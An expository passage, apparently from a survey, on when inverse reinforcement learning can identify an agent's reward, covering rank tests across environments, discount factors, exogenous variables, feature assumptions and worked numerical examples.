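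Cao and colleagues proved this graph result for a different problem, in which the observer must identify a reward from one agent in one environment but knows that the reward depends only on the state. Rolland and colleagues noticed that the two problems have the same condition. With such a reward, the agent's preferences among actions reflect only the values of the next states, so the actions must again differ enough for the observer to compare those values.

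For one class of problems, two discount factors are nearly always enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues consider a quadratic reward and a state that is a single number, equal to a linear function of the previous state and the action plus Gaussian noise. Any two discount factors work, provided the action affects the average of the next state. They don't state this condition, but without it the agent can't steer towards states with a higher reward, and part of the reward would have no effect on its choices.

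### Numerical experiments

Cao and colleagues tested the two-discount case on a randomly generated environment with 10 states and 5 actions, with a random reward and the temperature set to 1. They first used gradient descent to search for a reward and a value function that would reproduce the action probabilities of the exact soft-optimal policy at a discount factor of 0.95. From six random starting points, the search reproduced the policy almost perfectly but failed to recover the reward. They then searched for a single reward that would reproduce two policies, one at 0.95 and one at 0.25. This search consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors came from the optimiser and were about an order of magnitude smaller than with one policy.

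This shows that the theory works in one environment, but Cao and colleagues didn't check whether that environment met their theorem's condition. Rolland and colleagues checked the condition for 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was $2\times18-1=35$ every time.

A perfect score on random dynamics is limited evidence about real environments. When every matrix entry is random, rows are linearly dependent only by coincidence, so nearly any random pair will pass. Real environments are more likely to fail, as the courier's does, because most moves are impossible, some actions have the same effect, and some variables change on a fixed schedule.

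The second experiment of Rolland and colleagues is closer to such a case. It used a grid of 100 cells, where the agent moved up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall left it in place. With some probability, the agent instead took a random step to a neighbouring cell. This probability was 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, and both had a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward depended on the cell and on the direction, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. The rank condition held, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. The same was true when they kept the randomness fixed and changed only the discount factor.

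The walls are essential to this result. Suppose instead that an agent leaving one edge of the grid reappeared on the opposite edge, and that the cells were coloured like a chessboard. Every move, random or chosen, would then take the agent to a cell of the other colour, putting it in the courier's position. Its behaviour would never change in response to a bonus for all white cells, so neither a second discount factor nor a different amount of randomness could reveal it. With walls, the agent can stay on a white cell by pushing against the edge, so its choices near the edge depend on the bonus.

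### Environments chosen by the experimenter

The rank test relies on soft-optimal agents. A strictly optimal agent reveals less about its reward, so two environments seldom determine it. However, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if the experimenter can choose any dynamics, a logarithmic number of experiments recovers a strictly optimal agent's reward up to a constant and a positive scale factor, which is as fully as is theoretically possible.

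A simple scheme shows why so few experiments can be enough. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter already knows which state is best and which is worst. Because the constant and the scale are arbitrary, we can set their rewards to 1 and 0. In every other state, the experimenter offers the agent two actions. One keeps it where it is, and the other moves it permanently to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst state otherwise. A strictly optimal agent stays if the reward of its current state is above $p$ and leaves if it is below. If $p$ is always the midpoint of the range of possible rewards, each experiment halves that range, so ten experiments locate the reward to within about a thousandth. One environment can test all the states at once, with a different $p$ in each.

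This procedure requires the agent to understand each new environment and act optimally in it. The experimenter must also have almost unlimited control over the effects of the agent's actions, which is rarely realistic outside computer games and laboratory tasks.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a less controlled setting, in which a machine acts for a person in a sequence of tasks that share a reward. Whenever the machine acts suboptimally by the person's standards, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they would have done. The aim is to perform well in new tasks with few surprises, whereas earlier methods that used several environments tried to copy good behaviour in those environments. The person has to step in only when the machine's estimate of the reward leads to a bad decision, so the machine may never learn the parts of the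 reward that make no difference to the tasks it meets.

### A known end time

Sometimes a single environment contains enough variation. If the agent knows that the task will end after a fixed number of steps, its policy changes as the end approaches, because fewer steps remain to plan for. Each number of remaining steps acts like a separate environment with the same reward.

In the two-state environment, two decisions are enough. The discount factor is still 0.5 and the temperature is still 1, and the task ends after the second decision with no final reward. No later rewards affect the last decision, so the agent's log odds equal the differences between immediate rewards. In A it chooses each action half the time, so the two rewards there are equal. In B it stays with probability 0.731, so staying earns 1 more than switching. The observer still has to determine only how the rewards in A compare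 with those in B.

The first decision supplies this comparison. In A, the agent switches with probability 0.577, so the log odds are 0.310. Because the immediate rewards in A are equal, this is the discounted advantage of having the last decision in B, which must therefore be worth 0.620 before discounting. The value of a state at the last decision is $r(s,\text{stay})-\log\pi(\text{stay}|s)$, so

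$$0.620=r(B,\text{stay})-r(A,\text{stay})+0.313-0.693.$$

Staying in B therefore earns 1.00 more than staying in A, and the reward is known up to a constant.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem for deterministic environments with no final reward. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random dynamics and any known final reward. Their theorem has two conditions. First, from the starting state, the agent must have some chance of being in each state when it makes its last decision. Second, different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits. Each sequence gives a list of the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and $|S|$ of these lists must be linearly independent. If both conditions hold, at most one reward fits, up to a constant. If only the first holds, other rewards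 fit as well.

In deterministic environments, simpler conditions are enough. If the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within $d$ steps, then $d+1$ decisions suffice. In the example, $d=1$, so two decisions are enough. If the agent can't stay in its starting state, two loops through that state are enough if their lengths have no common factor. For instance, if the loops take two and three steps and every state is at most one step away, no more than seven decisions are needed.

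Knowing the end time doesn't help with the courier. At any step, they are either certain to be at the depot or certain to be in a town, so the first condition fails for every end time.

The method also requires the observer to see the task repeated many times, because the policy is different at each step and can't be estimated from one long record. The reward must also be the same at every step. If it can change over time, there is again a free value for every state at every step before the end.

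### A partner who changes the environment

When two parties interact, each is part of the other's environment, so one can vary the other's environment by changing its own behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower responds. The leader wants to learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy. The paper compares this approach to that of Rolland and colleagues, who vary the dynamics a single agent faces.

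Suppose a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a reserve, and a poacher who knows how often the ranger visits each part chooses where to hunt. If both split their time equally between the two parts, the poacher may be indifferent to the ranger or may be trying to avoid them. Both explanations fit the poacher's behavior, however long the ranger keeps to this schedule.

If the ranger instead spends 80 per cent of their time in the north, an indifferent poacher would still go north half the time, but one who gains 1 from hunting where the ranger isn't would go north only 35 per cent of the time at temperature 1. The poacher's log odds of going north depend linearly on the ranger's schedule, so observing the poacher under two different schedules is enough to predict their response to any other. The reward may also contain an amount that depends only on where the ranger goes. No schedule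 reveals this amount, but it doesn't affect the poacher's choice.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, even unlimited observations of the response to a single leader policy are not enough, whichever policy is used. Any method limited to such observations has at least an even chance of recommending a leader policy that falls short of the best by more than some fixed amount. Their method changes the leader's policy after each observation, choosing the one whose response should reveal the most about the reward. After enough initial exploration, the leader's shortfall after $K$ further observations is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $K$.

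In a simulated anti-poaching game with 50 random seeds, the method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that had the advantage of observing the players in equilibrium. The results cover games without states, in which each party makes a single choice per round, and require the poacher's reward to be a weighted sum of known features. Extending the method to games with several steps remains an open problem.

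### Finding a second environment in practice

The discount-factor result is hard to apply because few observers will find two agents with the same reward and different, known discount factors. People who differ in patience usually differ in other ways too, and an observer can't infer a discount factor from actions in one environment. In the two-state environment, suppose that the agents' true discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, but the observer takes the second to be 0.9. The equations still have a solution, so the observer can't detect the mistake from them. With the reward for staying in A set to 0, the observer would infer 0.09 for switching in A, 0.91 for staying in B and −0.19 for switching in B. These errors are small enough to leave the optimal plan unchanged here, but they might change it in another environment.

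Rolland and colleagues reply that one agent may be enough if its environment changes. An agent that adapts to new dynamics while its reward stays the same provides the same data as two agents in two environments. They see this as especially relevant to economics and finance, where conditions change constantly. In Sargent's football example, the observer could record how Houston plays with four downs and then, after a rule change, with six. The team would presumably still want to win, and the observer could learn the new dynamics from the rulebook.

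This reply only partly answers the objection. It assumes that one agent's reward is stable instead of assuming that two agents share a reward, which is often more plausible over a short period. An unknown discount factor is also less of a problem than with two agents, because there is only one to get wrong. But the agent must have had time to learn the new dynamics, or its behaviour will reflect mistaken beliefs about what its actions do.

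The agent must also treat each set of dynamics as permanent. An investor who expects a tax to be repealed next year acts differently from one who expects it to last. If the agent anticipates such changes, the observer has to include the current regime in the state. The periods before and after a change then belong to one larger environment, in which the regime is a variable the agent can't influence. Such exogenous variables create ambiguity, some of which remains no matter how many environments the observer sees.

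## Ambiguity that no available environment removes

Some parts of a reward function affect no choice in any environment the observer can find or arrange. One is a constant added to every reward, and another is the reward in states the agent never enters. A third is the part that depends only on exogenous variables, such as the weather, which the agent's actions cannot influence.

### The added constant and the unvisited states

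In environments that never end, the added constant never affects a choice. Cao and colleagues conclude that an observer cannot determine the constant without directly seeing the agent's reward or value in at least one state. An exit to somewhere with a known reward of 0 would also work. If the two-state agent could leave for good, it would stay in B under the true reward but leave at once if every reward were lower by 2.

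*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Rewards that depend only on the state are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The paper calls this ambiguity representational and considers it superficial, like a choice of units. It uses "experimental" for ambiguity that some experiment could remove.

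If no available environment lets the agent reach a state, the agent's behaviour is consistent with any reward there. Cao and colleagues point out a less obvious case, in which the agent starts in a state and never returns to it. For example, a pupil in her last year of school might be choosing a course for the next year. Her choice shows which course she prefers, but not how much she enjoys this year compared with later ones, because she leaves school whatever she chooses. If pupils could repeat the year, her decision whether to do so would give some evidence of that.

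### A bonus for sunny weather

Rolland and colleagues prove a more general result about exogenous variables. If one variable in the state depends only on its own previous value, the reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, no matter how many agents are observed. This holds even if the variable affects everything else in the environment and its own dynamics differ from one environment to the next.

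To see why, suppose the two-state environment also has weather. Each step is sunny or rainy with equal probability, regardless of the agent's actions and the earlier weather. The agent gets a bonus of 5 on every sunny step, on top of its usual reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the future bonuses are worth 2.5 on average, so every policy gains 7.5 if the agent starts in sunshine and 2.5 if it starts in rain. The agent can't choose its starting weather, so the bonus doesn't change its behavior.

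The general argument has the same form. Let $e$ be the exogenous variable, $P(e'|e)$ its dynamics, and $b(e)$ any bonus that depends on it alone. The total worth of the bonus satisfies

$$B(e)=b(e)+\gamma\sum_{e'}P(e'|e)\,B(e').$$

This equation has exactly one solution because $\gamma<1$, and it doesn't involve the action. The bonus raises the $Q$ value of every action by $B(e)$, so differences between actions stay the same and the bonus doesn't change how optimal or soft-optimal agents behave. A second environment with a different climate or discount factor changes $B$, but $B$ is still the same for all actions. If the variable has $m$ values, there are at least $m$ numbers the observer can never learn, one for each value, and one combination of them is the familiar constant.

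Rolland and colleagues prove this through the rank test for two environments. They look for a change to the two value functions that the test cannot detect, beyond the one that adds a constant to the reward. For a variable with two values, this means solving two linear equations in two unknowns. The determinant of the system is

$$(1-\gamma_2)(1+\gamma_2-\gamma_2p_1-\gamma_2p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that each value persists in the second environment. It is always positive, so such a change always exists and the rank always falls short.

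The same fact is useful to someone who already has a reward and wants a policy. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers rewards that are the sum of an exogenous part and a remainder. Over a fixed number of steps, the equation for the optimal value splits into one equation for each part, and only the equation for the remainder involves choosing actions. A learner can therefore drop the exogenous part and still find an optimal policy.

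Some exogenous variables are harder to spot than the weather. The courier who alternates between a depot and two towns is at the depot on every other step regardless of what they do, so whether they are at the depot or in a town is an exogenous variable. For the pupil, the exogenous variable is whether they are still at school. The tax regime an investor faces is also exogenous. The investor's trades under each regime show what they gain from one trade rather than another, but not which regime they would rather live under.

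Some weather-related rewards are hidden in one environment but not in another. Suppose the agent gets an extra 1 in A when it is sunny and loses 1 in A when it rains. It can't foresee the weather when it decides whether to go to A, and the two amounts average zero, so this reward doesn't affect its choices either. But in a second environment where 80 per cent of steps are sunny, arriving in A would bring an extra 0.6 on average, so the agent would go there more often, whereas a plain bonus for sunshine would still not affect its choices.

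### When the agent can change the weather

As long as the agent cannot affect the weather, the observer can set the sunshine bonus to any value without harming a plan. Now suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of reward at any step to guarantee that the next step is sunny, whether it stays or switches. This raises the chance of sunshine from one half to one, so with a bonus of 5 it adds $0.5\times0.5\times5=1.25$ in discounted reward. The agent should therefore make this trade at every step. Without the bonus it should never make it, and the break-even bonus is 4.

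A planner with the wrong fitted reward now loses true reward. If the fitted reward has a bonus of 5 but the true reward has none, the planner loses 1 at every step, or 2 in total. Its true total falls from 1 to −1 starting in A, and from 2 to 0 starting in B. If the bonus is real but the fitted reward omits it, the planner misses a net gain of 0.25 at every step, or 0.5 in total.

The new action also reveals the bonus. At temperature 1, a soft-optimal agent with a bonus of 5 would pay on 56 per cent of steps, and one without it on 27 per cent. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of ambiguity experimental because observing the agent in a suitable environment can remove it, but nobody could run that experiment without the new action.

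### What the harmlessness argument covers

If two rewards produce the same behaviour in every environment in a set, choosing one over the other cannot change behaviour in any of those environments. This follows from the general test for harmless ambiguity, because the data already include the behaviour that the planner would compute.

The argument is sound because it covers only environments in the set, but someone may use the reward in environments that were not open to observation. For example, a small investor's trades do not move share prices, so a reward fitted to the trades of many small investors could contain any bonus for rising prices and still match every trade. If a fund large enough to move the market optimised this reward, it might buy shares simply to push prices up. Records of small investors could not have ruled out such a bonus, however many markets and years they covered.

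*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that when an experimenter chooses from a fixed collection of environments, picking the most informative one each time is within logarithmic factors of the best possible selection of the same number of environments. The experimenter cannot remove any ambiguity that remains after using the whole collection.

The argument also assumes that the planner chooses as the model of the agent describes. A sunshine bonus doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises its expected total reward, but it can change those of an agent that dislikes risk. Suppose an agent must bet on whether tomorrow will be rainy or sunny, with equal odds and a prize of 2 for guessing right, and ranks bets by the average square root of its total reward. Without the bonus, the two bets are equally good. With a bonus of 5 for sunshine, betting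 on rain scores 1.83 and betting on sunshine 1.32, because the prize is worth more to this agent when it has nothing else. A planner that dislikes risk can therefore choose badly with a reward that is safe for a planner that maximises its expected total.

Even inside the set and with the right kind of agent, the guarantee covers only behaviour. Measuring welfare also requires knowing how exogenous variables affect reward, which behaviour does not reveal. With the bonus, an agent that starts in sunshine is 5 better off than one that starts in rain, and without it the two are equally well off. Agents behave the same in both cases, so a government cannot learn from their behaviour how much worse off a gloomier climate would make its citizens, unless they can respond to it, such as by moving away. Behaviour also cannot show whether an agent's life contains more good than bad, because the added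 constant can change the total from positive to negative or the reverse.

### Assuming that the reward depends only on the state

An analyst who cannot get more data can still rule out some of the rewards that fit the existing data by assuming something about the reward's form. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but the data alone do not justify ruling those rewards out.

A common choice is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues use this assumption in a learning method that fits the sum of a reward $g(s)$ and a shaping term $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$. The shaping term absorbs the value function, which would otherwise distort the reward. They prove that if the true reward is state-only and the dynamics are deterministic and meet a further condition, then $g$ is the true reward and $h$ is the value function, each up to a constant. They tested the method on randomly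 generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the only reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. They report that it can recover the true reward in such small problems. The true reward was state-only by design, so the experiment tests the method only when its assumption holds.

Cao and colleagues corrected the conditions under which assuming a state-only reward is enough to identify it. They note that Fu and colleagues do not make the role of the agent's actions precise, and that Fu's condition is too weak on some readings. If some state-only reward fits the observed policy, it is identified up to a constant exactly when an unrestricted reward could be identified in the same environment by observing the agent's policy under two discount factors.

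When every action has a deterministic outcome, the test is therefore again whether the graph of states is connected. The same test is valid if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. If neither condition holds, a connected graph is not sufficient. Cao and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent with a single action that can lead to any state. The graph is connected, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behavior reveals nothing about its reward.

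The weather example fails for a similar reason. It has four states, A and B in sunshine and in rain, and any of them can come next, so the graph is connected. But the agent has only two actions for four possible next states, and neither action affects the chance of sunshine. Assuming a state-only reward therefore doesn't rule out the sunshine bonus, because the bonus depends only on the state.

If the assumption is false, the data sometimes expose the error. No state-only reward fits the soft-optimal agent of the original two-state environment, for instance. In general, the policy must satisfy

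$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,a_0)\big]v(s')$$

for some function $v$, with $a_0$ any fixed action. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so most policies fail. When no $v$ works, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the one that comes closest by least squares, which makes the fitted reward depend on the action as little as possible in that sense.

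At other times a false assumption fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing "switch" in state A and 1 for choosing "stay" in state B, wherever these actions lead. At temperature 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, it chooses each of them 73 per cent of the time. An agent that gets 2 on every step in B and nothing in A behaves identically, so an analyst who assumes a state-only reward will conclude that the agent is rewarded for being in B. If the two actions in A then swap effects, a planner that starts in A and uses this inferred reward will choose "stay" to reach B. It will earn a discounted total of 1 under the true reward, when it could have earned 2 by choosing "switch" and remaining in A.

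### Assuming few changes or few features

The ambiguity is much larger when the reward may change over time. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study two ways to select a reward in this case, for soft-optimal agents in tasks with a fixed number of steps.

The sparsity assumption is that the reward rarely changes, so the algorithm looks for the reward that explains the policy with the fewest changes. It starts at the end of the task and extends a single reward backwards for as long as that reward can explain the policy. When it no longer can, the algorithm records a change and starts a new interval. This finds the minimum because making each interval as long as possible never increases the number of changes.

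The low-rank assumption is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. The smallest number of features that can produce the rewards is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step. Minimising rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

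They tested the first method on a grid of 25 cells with tasks of 50 steps, using ten random rewards that each changed five times. It found all five changes every time, both when given the exact policy and when it estimated the policy from 8 million trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found only 1.1. The method never reported too many changes, because it allows for error in the estimated policy and picks the simplest explanation within that margin. The scores measure only the timing of the changes, so they don't show whether the reward between changes was right.

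To test the second method, they built a reward from two features, one for a home cell and one for a cell with water, with weights that drifted over time. They then computed policies for the fitted reward in two altered grids and scored them by how well they predicted an agent with the true reward. Higher scores are better:

| Policy | Grid with added walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
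| Computed from the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Computed from the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward closed about 94 per cent of the gap between copying and knowing the true reward in the first grid, and about 73 per cent in the second. It also beat two earlier methods in both grids. These results are encouraging, but the true reward again had the structure that the method assumes.

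A real agent's reward may lack that structure, and it may be impossible to tell from the data. In a task of fixed length, the clock is an exogenous variable. Adding 10 to the reward for every action at the third step would not affect behaviour, so a reward that changes in this way at every step produces the same behaviour as one that does not change over time. The sparsity rule would return the unchanging reward. That reward still predicts the agent's behaviour in the same task, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent's actual reward had been stable.

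### Assuming known features

The low-rank method has to estimate the features. An analyst who already knows them can make the stronger assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, and then only has to find the $d$ weights. Rolland and colleagues extend the rank test to this case. The unknowns are now the two value functions and the weights, and the matrix has extra rows that require the fitted reward to equal the weighted sum. If some combination of the features is constant, a rank of $2|S|+d-1$ identifies the reward up to an added constant. If no combination is constant, a rank of $2|S|+d$ identifies the reward exactly, because the assumption then rules out the added constant.

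An analyst who assumed that only staying in B could earn anything would need only the two-state environment. Among the rewards that fit the behaviour, only the true one gives zero for the other three actions, so the analyst would infer that staying in B earns exactly 1. They would get the same answer if the agent's real reward were the look-alike, because the behaviour would be the same.

Rolland and colleagues tried this approach on an economic model of a firm, which they call Strebulaev–Whited after the two economists whose work it comes from. The state consists of the firm's capital $k$ and its productivity $z$, and each period the firm chooses an investment rate $a$. Capital then becomes $(1-\delta)k+ak$, where $\delta$ is the rate of depreciation. Productivity follows a random process that persists from one period to the next,

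$$\ln z'=\rho\ln z+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a normally distributed shock. The firm can't influence it, so productivity is exogenous. With 20 levels each of capital and productivity, the model has 400 states, and the firm has 20 possible investment rates.

One comparison used two environments, with shock standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. To identify the reward up to a constant, the matrix must have rank $2\times400-1=799$. Its rank was 552, so 247 free parameters remain besides the constant.

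Productivity's 20 values account for only 19 of the 247, although Rolland and colleagues present the remaining ambiguity as the expected result of an exogenous variable. Most of the rest must come from the choice of environments. Capital follows the same rule in both, so potential shaping that depends only on capital changes the reward identically in both and stays hidden, which accounts for another 19. More generally, comparing the two environments cannot reveal any potential whose expected value in the next period is the same at both volatilities, and such potentials presumably make up the remainder. A second environment with a different depreciation rate or discount factor could therefore remove much of the ambiguity that this pair leaves.

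The assumption about features removes all of this ambiguity. The first feature is the firm's output, which is productivity times next period's capital raised to a power below 1. The second is capital after depreciation, and the third is investment. An analyst can read the first from an income statement and the second from a balance sheet. In the true reward, the three features have weights of 1, 1 and −1, so the firm values output and the capital it could sell, and pays for what it invests. With these features, the rank is 803, which equals $2\times400+3$, so the reward is identified exactly, including the constant. The numerical solution matched the true reward.

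This precision depends on what the features leave out. Suppose the firm's owner also enjoys periods of high productivity, regardless of how much the firm invests. Adding productivity itself as a fourth feature would raise the required rank to 804, but the actual rank would stay at 803, because no investment decision depends on that enjoyment. With only three features, the method would return the weights 1, 1 and −1 whether or not the owner felt this way.

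Rolland and colleagues also fitted a reward to the two environments without using any features. It differed visibly from the true reward but gave the same policy in a third environment, where the standard deviation of the shock was 0.6. The third environment changed only the behaviour of productivity, so any leftover shaping that depended on capital alone did not affect the policy. A new depreciation rate would have changed how investment affects capital, and the fitted reward could have given the wrong policy.

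## Testing whether the remaining ambiguity is harmless in a target environment

A fitted reward can differ from the true one and still give the right policy in a new environment, as happened in the investment model when productivity became more volatile. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for when an analyst can rely on this. The test uses the dynamics and discount factors of the observed environments and of the target environment, where someone wants to use the reward. It needs no data on behaviour in the target, so an analyst can run it before anyone acts there.

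### An observation that would add nothing

The remaining ambiguity is harmless in the target environment exactly when observing a soft-optimal agent there, acting on the true reward, would rule out none of the rewards that fit the earlier observations. The agent's behaviour would rule out any reward that gives a different policy in the target, so if it would rule out none, all the fitting rewards give the same policy there.

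A comparison of two ranks settles the question. Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix $M$ from the earlier rank test for the two observed environments. Adding the target gives a larger matrix:

$$M_{123}=\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}&0\\ \vdots&\vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}&0\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&0&I-\gamma_3T^3_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&0&I-\gamma_3T^3_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}.$$

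The ambiguity is harmless in the target if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}M_{12}=\operatorname{rank}M_{123}-|S|.$$

As in the earlier test, the rank on the left side, $\operatorname{rank}M_{12}$, leaves $2|S|-\operatorname{rank}M_{12}$ free numbers in the reward. An agent in the target adds $|S|$ unknowns, its own values, and the rank must rise by $|S|$ just to determine them. If it rises by exactly $|S|$, the reward has as many free numbers as before. Any rise beyond $|S|$ equals the number of free numbers that observing the agent would remove.

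Any two rewards that fit both observed policies differ by a change that is potential shaping in each observed environment. If the test passes, that change is also potential shaping in the target, though the potential may differ. All fitting rewards then rank the target's policies the same way, so the ambiguity is harmless for a strictly optimal planner as well as a soft-optimal one. If the test fails, the observed policies allow some change that is not potential shaping in the target, and Rolland and colleagues prove that some fitting reward then gives the wrong soft-optimal policy there. Adding any multiple of that change to a fitting reward gives another fitting reward. If the target has only one best policy, a large enough multiple will make a strictly optimal planner choose the wrong policy too.

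### Two climates and two targets

Suppose an observer has watched two agents in the two-state environment with weather, which has four states. Half of all steps are sunny for one agent and 80 per cent for the other, and both have a discount factor of 0.5. The rank of $M_{12}$ is 5, but identifying the reward up to a constant would require a rank of 7. Three free numbers remain. Two are the added constant and the bonus for sunshine, which the observer could not identify in any climate. The third is the difference in potential between A and B, which remains unidentified because the two environments share a discount factor and the same rules for moving between A and B.

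In a target where only 20 per cent of steps are sunny, the rank of $M_{123}$ is 9, and $9-4=5$, so the test passes. A planner using the look-alike reward with a bonus of 5 for sunshine added would still find the right policy. The second climate was necessary because an observer who had seen only the half-sunny climate could not rule out a reward of 1 in A in sunshine and −1 in A in rain, which would make an agent avoid A in the rainy target.

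If the target keeps the half-sunny climate but the two actions swap effects in A, the rank of $M_{123}$ is 10 instead. Since $10-4=6$, the test fails by one. An observation in this target would determine the potential difference between A and B, which is also what led the planner with the look-alike reward to loop in A. A fitted reward that is safe under any change of weather can therefore be unsafe under a change in how the agent moves.

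With a single observed environment, the test is simpler and uses one matrix, with the blocks for that environment and the target placed side by side. Its rank must equal $|S|$, as it does when the two environments are identical.

### Carrying a reward over to a new discount factor

Suppose an observer has seen agents with two different discount factors in the same environment and wants to predict how an agent with a third would act. This is always possible if the two observations identify the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues show that it is also possible whenever some action $a_0$ commutes with every other action $a$, meaning that taking $a_0$ and then $a$ leads to the same probabilities for the final state as taking $a$ and then $a_0$. A "wait" action that always leaves the agent where it is meets this condition.

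Their proof constructs the required value function directly, but a different route shows why commuting matters. As before, a change to the reward that stays hidden at discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ comes from a function $u$ on the states whose expected value one step ahead doesn't depend on the current action. Call that expected value $z(s)$. At a third discount factor $\gamma_3$, the hidden change has the same effect on choices as a reward proportional to

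$$(\gamma_3-\gamma_1)(\gamma_3-\gamma_2)\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,z(s').$$

The product in front of the sum is zero at the two observed discount factors. The sum is the expected value of $u$ two steps ahead, so the remaining ambiguity matters only if the current action can affect that value.

If $a_0$ commutes with every action, no action can affect the expected value of $u$ at any later step. Suppose the agent takes $a$ and then $a_0$. Swapping the two actions doesn't change the probability of ending up in each state, and it makes $a$ the last action. The last action never affects the expected value of $u$, so $a$ doesn't affect it. Repeating the argument extends this to all later steps. The remaining ambiguity is therefore harmless at every discount factor, like a bonus for sunshine when no action affects the weather.

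Rolland and colleagues also give a case with three states and two actions where the test fails. Whichever action the agent takes, its chance of being in state 3 at the next step is 30 per cent from state 1, 20 per cent from state 2 and 50 per cent from state 3. But the actions differ in how often they lead to state 1 rather than state 2, and state 3 is easier to reach from state 1. The agent can therefore influence its chance of being in state 3 two steps later. The rank of $M_{12}$ is 4, while $\operatorname{rank}M_{123}-|S|$ is 5.

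Failing the test does not always mean a large error. Suppose the observed discount factors in this case are 0.5 and 0.9 and the target's is 0.7. The hidden change would have to alter the fitted rewards by more than 300 in every state, and by more than 1,100 in state 3, to have the same effect as a reward that favours one action over the other by 4. An analyst who knew that rewards were small could ignore the hidden change.

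The commuting condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it depends only on the dynamics and not on which part of the reward remains hidden. For example, the actions of the courier who alternates between a depot and two towns don't commute, since from a town, the second action decides where the courier ends up. The test still passes, because the only hidden part besides the constant is a bonus for being at the depot, and the courier is there on every other step at any discount factor. In a walled grid, "up" and "down" don't commute at the top edge, because going up and then down leaves the agent one cell lower, while going down and then up returns it to the edge. Rolland and colleagues found that two discount factors were still enough to predict behaviour at a third in such a grid, even with wind.

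### Windy Gridworld

Windy Gridworld is their main test of the theory when the reward cannot be identified. It has 100 cells and four wind directions, which makes 400 states. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, with some randomness, and the wind then pushes it one more cell. The wind direction is drawn afresh at every step from a fixed distribution, whatever the agent does, so it is an exogenous variable. The true reward is the same as in their grid without wind.

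They generated environments with different random wind distributions and added observed agents one at a time. Each of the first four agents narrowed the set of rewards that fit the observed behavior, but further agents did not narrow it any more. The reward was still not identified, and the recovered reward differed from the true one. But the test now passed for new wind distributions, and under a distribution that none of the four agents had faced, the policy computed from the recovered reward matched the policy for the true reward.

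They conjecture that the number is four because there are four wind directions. A short argument supports this. Any distribution over four directions is a weighted sum of four others in general position, with weights that add to 1 but may be negative. A reward that depends on cell and wind together can stay hidden only if it balances out in each observed distribution. If it balances out in all four, it also balances out in any such combination of them. The same reasoning explains why two climates were enough for weather with two values.

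The matching policy is weak evidence, because the theorem guarantees it when the policies and dynamics are known exactly, as they were here. The count is more informative, because it suggests that the number of agents needed grows with the variety of the wind and not with the 400 states. The guarantee is also narrow. If only the wind varies between the observed environments, at least 103 numbers in the reward stay free: one for each cell and one for each wind direction, minus one because both sets can add the same constant to the reward. The free numbers for the cells are harmless when the wind changes, but they could cause errors if a wall is added inside the grid.

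### Predicting responses to economic policy

Economists encountered the same problem in models of dynamic discrete choice, where they call the reward a payoff and a change to the environment a counterfactual. These models replace the bonus for randomness with a random shock to each option's payoff, which the agent sees and the economist doesn't. When the shocks follow a type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are those of a soft-optimal agent.

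Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are generally not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined exactly how much is left unidentified. For every choice of discount factor, shock distribution, and current and future payoffs of one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. Given the discount factor and the shock distribution, the data identify the difference in value between two plans. In one plan, the agent takes some action now and the reference action next. In the other, it takes the reference action both times. In both plans, it chooses optimally after that.

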